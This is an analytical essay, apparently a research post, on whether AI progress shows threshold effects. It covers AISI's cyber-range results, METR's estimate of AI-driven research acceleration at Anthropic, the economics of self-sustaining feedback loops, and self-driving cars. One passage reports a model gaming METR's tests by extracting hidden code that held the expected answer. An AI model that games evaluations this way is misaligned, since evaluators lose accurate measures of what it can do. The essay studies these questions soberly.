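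Agents may also have crossed a threshold that METR's trials could not detect. Once an agent is reliable enough to leave alone, a developer can run several at once, and the time spent on each task becomes a poor measure of total output. A developer who runs three agents might finish each task no faster than before and still get far more done. If this change happened in late 2025, it would have appeared in METR's data mainly as unreliable records of time spent.

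### A simulated company network

The most abrupt recent result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. AISI has models try to break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger protections than AISI's earlier ranges, and its designers did not plant a weakness for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the range without human help.

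The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and so were some of Windows's built-in protections. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations depend on. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended,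 although they still had no login details.

AISI says a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could also have improved the models' results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

A model can go from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt without its underlying success rate rising from 0% to 100%. A model that succeeds 76% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. If Sol also had 12 attempts, a true success rate of 22% would have given it about a 5% chance of failing them all. A rise from 22% to 76% would be large, but much easier to explain than a rise from 0% to 100%.

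### How much the models had improved

A result counts as a threshold effect only if it also follows from a small gain in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, and each doubling brings about five points on the ECI, two months of progress would typically add about three points. The real gap between these two models may have been larger.

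Time horizons don't provide a better figure. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat. Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The security company Irregular ran several sets of hacking tests on the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates that can be compared with the result on the range. The last column below uses the odds of success (successes per failure). On an S-curve like the one behind the ECI, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever a model starts, so the column shows how far each model moved along the curve.

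| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Zero Energy, smallest likely change | 22% | 76% | 11 |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of its most difficult tasks, so Astra had not become good at everything.

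The gain in hacking ability was clearly not small. The success rate more than doubled on complete attacks and more than quadrupled on the easy FrontierCyber tasks. For comparison, three ECI points would multiply the odds of success by about 2.5 on a test where scores rise with ECI as steeply as in the earlier pair of FrontierMath scores. That increase is close to the smallest gain in the table and much less than the largest.

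Success still seems to have risen more steeply on Zero Energy than on most of Irregular's tests. The odds of success rose at least elevenfold on the range, compared with two- to fourfold on three of the four graded measures. Success should rise steeply on a task with many stages, so the result supports the mechanism behind the usefulness threshold. But the rise followed a substantial improvement in the relevant skills.

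### What a failed attempt can hide

AISI's results also show a more gradual improvement than the headline suggests. On an earlier range called The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. On a second range, the Anthropic model succeeded in 3 of 10. A gradualist would expect intermediate success rates like these. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results for only three models, all from OpenAI, and a model with abilities between those of Sol and Astra might have solved it some of the time.

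The two Astra models look identical if only success counts, but GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and $429 worth of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168, a cut of more than 60% in both. With a budget of $200 per attempt, the newer model would usually succeed, and the money would usually run out before the older one finished. The threshold would then fall between the two Astra models instead of between Sol and Astra.

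Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, Sol might succeed where it failed if it had more time, more computing power or a different setup. More generally, AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

Changing the software around a model can greatly improve its performance. The ARC-AGI-3 test has models play unfamiliar games and work out the rules as they go. The test's standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to make sense of the game again every time. The software also dropped the earliest moves once the history became too long. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the old history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced only about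 a sixth as much text, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

This may be the cleanest example so far of a small change with a large effect, because the model itself stayed the same. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that poor memory could hold back an otherwise capable system. However, the figures come from OpenAI, which wanted to show its model at its best, and the effect was a higher score in a set of games. The change also only stopped the test software from discarding notes that the model could already use, and did not fix a general lack of memory in the model.

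### Better models with similar outcomes

Large gains in capability can also have little effect. By 2025, language models did well on written biology tests, and many people expected them to help beginners in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the full sequence of core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

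In groups of this size, those percentages mean four people against five, so the result is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. The margin of error is wide enough to include a near doubling of the completion rate with AI. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with AI probably also got further through the intermediate steps.

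The dispute over emergent abilities applies here too, because counting only people who finished every stage may hide progress towards finishing. If AI made beginners somewhat better at each stage, a better model could sharply raise the completion rate. The trial's results are consistent with that, and also with the simpler explanation that on-screen advice does little for people who lack practical skill. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what the much stronger systems of late 2026 would do.

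Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), adds that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce this gap. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.3 times faster, which is about what Demirer, Musolff and Yang observed. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems that only appear when people use the program. Some of the extra activity may also have been worth less than the code people wrote before. The study's headline figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and downloads depend on demand for new software as well as supply.

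Either explanation would count against a simple version of the usefulness threshold. AI has improved most at coding, and many developers now refuse to code without it. If crossing the threshold for one task were enough to transform the larger process, finished software should be one of the first places where the effect appears.

### What separates the two groups of cases

The cases differ most clearly in how much of the job the AI system did. In Zero Energy, it did everything from the starting point to the goal, so better performance at each stage improved the final result. In the laboratory, people still had to do the physical work, and in software companies they still had to review and release the code. This human work limited the effect of improvements in the AI's share.

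Being able to check results quickly also helped. An agent attacking a simulated network soon finds out whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again, while a beginner in a laboratory may learn only days later that a step has failed, and not learn why. As AI improves, success rates should therefore rise sooner and more steeply on tasks with quick feedback.

But the groups also differ in where researchers looked for the effect. The large changes happened in simulations and games, while the small ones happened in real laboratories and software projects. Tests leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR's *Notes* reports that, in one set of experiments, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests. A model could therefore cross the threshold for passing a test well before the threshold for being useful to maintainers.

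The same gap may exist in hacking. Drawing on AISI's account, Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an attacker outside the simulation would have to get around the safeguards on public models, find a way into the network and avoid the people defending it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. So AI may already have crossed the threshold for the worst-protected companies, but may be some way from crossing it for the best-protected ones.

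These explanations lead to different expectations about research. If AI's effect depends mainly on the share of the work it can do, it should have large effects wherever it can run a whole project, even in the real world, and a small gain could matter a great deal once only one human step is left. If the main problem is the gap between tests and reality, even a system that handles complete projects in tests may disappoint in practice, because the tests left out some of the difficulty.

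A better experiment would randomly assign comparable researchers one of two neighbouring models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and give them the same kinds of tasks. METR's trials and the biology trial compared people with and without AI, so they measured the total benefit of a system but provide little evidence about the last improvement. AISI compared neighbouring models under the same conditions, but without people using them. To detect a usefulness threshold in research, an experiment would need to compare neighbouring models with people using them, and it would have to count finished results that other researchers consider worth having.

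## How close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration

A developer could also work out how close AI research is to the feedback threshold by measuring how much more research its staff complete with each slightly better model. The threshold is reached when these gains are large enough to keep the feedback loop going. No company has published this measurement, but economists have calculated how large the gains would have to be, and METR has looked for signs of the loop inside Anthropic.

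### Three links in the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stop growing. In the loop they describe, research makes algorithms more efficient, so training a model of a given capability takes less computing power. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, which get more research done.

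Economists measure the strength of such a link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The strengths of the three links multiply, and acceleration sustains itself if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to software research, as before, u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI, and c is the number of ECI points gained by multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7). Using e keeps the formula short.

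Suppose r is 1 and each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to add roughly 15%. At 10% per point, research effort rises by only about half and the loop fades, while at 20% it more than doubles and the loop grows.

Eth and Davidson's model assumes that AI does all the research, so u × c equals 1 and only r matters. In today's companies, people and experiments still limit what better models can add, so u × c may be much smaller.

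### How to measure each link

An outsider can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, if both have grown steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency triples every year in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For the whole training process, estimates range from a 3.5-fold to a 10-fold increase per year.

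Research effort combines human researchers, the chips they use for experiments and the chips that run AI models as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend their money where it buys the most research. Staff numbers at leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Spending on AI assistants is unknown. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share must have started at 1% or less.

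The third link, c, is the best measured. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time training computing power doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e. Cunningham and colleagues assume that halving the computing power a model needs has the same effect as doubling the supply.

That assumption may be wrong, because other researchers have found that algorithms improve faster for large training runs than for small ones. An appendix to the paper describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power used for training. In that case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms but see little benefit until their company bought more chips.

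The second link, u, is the hardest to measure. Ideally, a company would give some researchers a slightly better model than others and compare their output. A cruder method takes the increase in the number of AI researcher copies that would be worth as much as one ECI point, and multiplies it by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Older estimates put that increase at about 15% to 30%. If r is 1 and the increase is 30%, running AI would have to take up more than half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 15%, even a share of 100% would fall just short.

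### The September calculation

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. With c at 6.5, the loop sustains itself if u is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

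Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That gives the loop 9 ÷ 15, or somewhat under 0.6, of the strength it needs, so they conclude that it is not yet self-sustaining. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, Claude would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

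The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing that people judge such effects badly.

But the calculation can also miss a loop that has only recently become strong. An average gain of 9% per point over 16 points could include almost no gain from the early points and a large gain from the last few. If the whole fourfold improvement came from the last nine points or fewer, those points added an average of at least 15% each, and the loop was already at the threshold when the period ended. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

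The result is also sensitive to r. The table keeps their other figures and changes only how fast efficiency grows.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.2 |

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the loop was already above the threshold, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the ECI. If efficiency grew tenfold each year and training computing power four- to fivefold, c would imply a gain of about 25 ECI points a year. If efficiency only tripled, the gain would be about 17 points, close to the recent pace of roughly five points every 3.6 months. So the middle row is the most plausible, although estimates of computing power for models since 2024 are uncertain.

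### Why Naam puts the loop further from the threshold

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. His chart of the loop uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement is about the model's inputs.

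The paper's own data can produce a gap of about that size:

1. The fourfold gain that engineers reported applies to their own work, and research also needs chips. One estimate in the paper is that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.
2. If labour therefore has a weight of one third, labour that is four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.
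3. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is about 3% per point.
4. The loop needs about 15% per point, so it would have to be about five times stronger.
5. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the gain is about 1.4% per point and the loop would have to be about 11 times stronger.

This reconstruction may not use the same inputs as Naam, but it shows where the difference with Cunningham and colleagues could come from. They note that a gain in human work usually produces a smaller gain in research output, but they don't reduce their 9% to account for this.

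Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that he could be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

Whether a small change could carry the loop across the threshold depends on how far below it the loop is. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, dropping human checks nearly doubled the reproduction number, which plays the same role as the loop's strength here. A similar increase would raise a loop's strength from just under 0.6 to slightly above the threshold of 1, but a loop starting at 0.2 would still be less than halfway there.

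### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both September estimates try to predict the effect of the loop from its parts. METR instead looked for the effect directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data on training methods, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and the company's own analyses and forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

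METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speedup was 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one.

Haiku 5.5's system card, the technical report that came with the model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training finished between July and October.

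In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models show capability still rising at a faster rate after the jump at Claude Mythos. The public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The difference matters for threshold effects because a single jump could come from one good idea or one unusually large training run, while a feedback loop should produce a lasting increase in pace.

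METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that 2, so most of today's progress would happen without it.

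METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### How much weight the assessment can bear

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and there was some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that withholding the information makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up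 would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

That is a reasonable motive, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. The result seems to have surprised METR's own staff, which counts in favour of that judgement here. According to Mowshowitz, the staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

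The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may be improving much more slowly at the messier parts of research, such as deciding which result to trust. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like acceleration.

Bot Mutiny gives two further results that show how much the estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look too steep. In that case, 1.4 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic as well. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

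The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, since even the lowest of these figures is above 1, but the evidence that its pace has doubled is considerably weaker.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's staff estimate much larger productivity gains than METR does. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

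The two sets of numbers can both be roughly right, because under the bottleneck formula, making 55% of the work 12 times faster only doubles overall speed. But METR's earlier trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so exaggeration probably explains part of the difference.

Records of work don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. If code has a weight of one third in research, for example, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

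Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI systems may write longer code for the same job, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and the gap between coding activity and finished software in the wider industry is another reason to be cautious about it.

However, Anthropic's published estimate has sometimes been lower than others. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*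 reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. A company can have reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play it down to regulators, so it is hard to know whether its figures are too high or too low.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that in November the company also published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had changed over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A shared record could be useful because it depends much less on what employees believe, but it covers only pretraining and does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

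### What AI can do without people

The acceleration that METR measured came mainly from people working with AI. By McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".

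An independent test gives some idea of what AI agents still lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the failure is consistent with the suspicion that AI is now good at carrying out research and much worse at judging it.

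Other evidence on judgement is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is probably easier than noticing that the whole project is failing, so a model could do well in Anthropic's study and still fail the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

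This limits what autonomous agents currently add to the loop. If a person has to read every finished project and discards most of them, the reading grows in proportion to the number of agents. People who direct agents closely can avoid much of that waste, which may be why most of the measured speed-up has come from AI assisting people.

### Why a doubled pace does not show a crossing

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate and the strength of the loop is s, the pace of progress eventually settles at

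1 / (1 − s)

times what it would be without feedback. This is the same formula as for the chain of neutrons in a pile below its critical point. A loop of strength 0.5 doubles the pace and then leaves it there. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

The pace takes time to settle, so a single measurement is ambiguous. The table starts from a pace of 1 without feedback and assumes that each round of development gains extra speed in proportion to the previous round's pace.

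| Strength of the loop | Pace after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | no limit |

If a company's pace has doubled, its feedback loop could have a strength of 0.5 and have reached its full effect, a strength of 0.7 and still be building up, or a strength above the threshold and have only just started. METR mainly compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since then. That comparison can show that progress became faster, but not whether it is still getting faster.

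The successive estimates for Anthropic hint that the pace might be increasing. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The figures then rose to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 with the unreleased models. If the pace had been constant since October 2025, adding newer models should not systematically raise the estimate. But all three figures fit within METR's confidence interval, so the rise could easily be noise.

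Some of the help from AI also comes from outside the loop. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses for training, but running AI assistants takes computing power too. When a company moves chips from other uses to its assistants, the assistants get more done even if they are no better than before. OpenAI's hundredfold increase came partly from such a shift. No company can keep doing this for long, because the assistants' share of its computing power cannot exceed 100%.

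A loop can also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part eventually needs no computing power, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and the loop weakens as the other part takes up more of the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

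AI is likely to first improve the parts that can be tested quickly and automatically, and METR's estimate covers the same kind of task. A spurt could therefore raise benchmark scores steeply while broader abilities improved at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one if, for example, AI systems trying to raise scores found a way to learn from far less data.

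Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has declared it met based on the models it expects to build. A loop of strength 0.5 would be enough to cross this policy threshold.

### Whether the November evidence changes the September estimates

METR's results allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, a pace of 2 would have been 1.2 without AI. AI then makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast, and a loop of strength 0.4 would produce that speedup once the pace had settled. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures, with the 80% share unchanged.

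| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.14 | 0.53 |

All four values are below 1, which supports the September conclusion that the loop had not been sustaining itself. The main estimate is above Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 and below Cunningham and colleagues' figure of just under 0.6.

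Naam's estimate fits less well than theirs. A loop of strength 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11% to 25% faster, so he can be right only if METR's figure is near the bottom of its range or if AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR believes. Either is possible, since the comparison with all developers gives 1.4 and the 80% is a guess. Naam could also reply that benchmark scores exaggerate progress on real research, as he has argued elsewhere.

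For Cunningham and colleagues, the new evidence matters more for the direction than the level. Their 9% estimate relied on a survey they distrusted, and METR's figure, which comes from a different method, suggests a loop of broadly similar strength. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR and METR supported the paper.

The values in the table are also more likely to underestimate the loop on well-specified tasks than to overestimate it. They assume that the pace has finished adjusting and that AI gave no help before October 2025. If either assumption is wrong, the loop is stronger than the table shows, and if the pace is still climbing steeply, the loop's strength could be above 1.

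The Slack polls are weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the increase from 6 times to 12 times had been a real doubling of research effort, it would have met the 15% condition as long as the new model was less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. If the doubling applied only to people's own work, and labour has a weight of one third, the new model would have had to be less than 1.5 points ahead. Anthropic has not published the difference between the two models' ECI scores.

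The most useful new measurement would be Anthropic's pace over the next year. If rounds of development take six months, a loop of strength 0.5 would leave that pace near 2 in late 2027, while a loop that had only just reached the threshold would raise it to about 4. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed in the following weeks. That analysis could narrow the range sooner if it separated recent months from the rest of the year.

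Anthropic's plans will complicate the comparison, because a slower year could mean either that the loop was weak or that the company slowed the loop deliberately. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

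## How long a system can stay just below a threshold, and why that period is unstable

A system stays just below a threshold until something supplies the small gain it lacks, which can take weeks or many years. Self-driving cars are the standard example of a long wait, and they also show how easily people misjudge how close a system is to the threshold.

### The long wait for self-driving cars

Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle that drove itself on roads in 1986, and one of its successors later steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Some later progress was abrupt. In March 2004, the American military research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered about 7 of the 150 miles. Nineteen months later, on a 132-mile course, 22 of the 23 finalists went farther than the 2004 leader had, and five finished.

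Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, once rode around Palo Alto for about half an hour in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. Nobody had to intervene, and he thought self-driving was imminent, as he recalled in a talk reported by Electrek (2025). He dated the ride to 2013 in that talk, but to "2014 or something like that" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

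Waymo (2020) describes the steps that led to driverless rides for the public. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode through Austin in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. A trial with selected passengers began in the Phoenix area in 2017. In 2020, before the public launch, between 5% and 10% of Waymo's rides had no driver, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to its ordinary customers, only around Phoenix, and said that all its rides would be driverless for the time being. The share of driverless rides therefore rose from at most 10% to 100% almost at once, although the cars were probably hardly better than a week earlier.

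Waymo has grown quickly since then, providing 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Waymo, 2026). By late October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo estimates that over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

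People still help the cars from a distance. Karpathy told Patel that the companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. According to Hubbard's figures, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, while the fleet drove 33.3 million miles. If each stop takes three minutes of someone's time and the cars average 20 miles per hour, staff spend about one hour helping for every 200 hours of driving. The real staffing must be higher, because people also have to be on standby, but most of the human work has gone.

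Waymo has crossed one threshold, because its cars no longer need a driver, but it may not yet cover its costs. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, although Alphabet doesn't say how much of that was Waymo's. A company can also fall back below a threshold. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. The forecasting site FutureSearch reports that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides again in November, after California restricted them.

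### When the wait is long

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

This gives a rough check on the Palo Alto ride. Suppose the car completed 90% of such drives in 2013, and each was 15 miles long. Patel mentions a human error rate of one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about one in 27,000 drives. Cutting failures from one in ten to one in 27,000 takes about three and a half more nines. At Tesla's pace, that is roughly six to nine years, and the actual wait was six or seven. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate combines Tesla's pace with another company's car and a guess about how good that car was. Even a car that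 fails on one drive in five will give a perfect demonstration 80% of the time, so the car could look almost finished when most of the work probably remained.

The number of nines a job requires depends on how much harm a failure does. The researcher in the earlier example saves time by skipping a 25-minute check once the system is right about 98.9% of the time, because an uncaught failure loses 40 hours. If a failure lost 400 hours, the system would need to be right about 99.9% of the time, and at 4,000 hours, about 99.99%. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about one nine. Driving is an extreme case. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, even though a backup driver was at the wheel, and Uber suspended its tests in the state.

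Slow progress also keeps a system below a threshold for longer, even when the gap is small. A system three ECI points short of a threshold would need a year to cross it if models improved by three points a year. AI progress could slow if chips or useful training data ran short.

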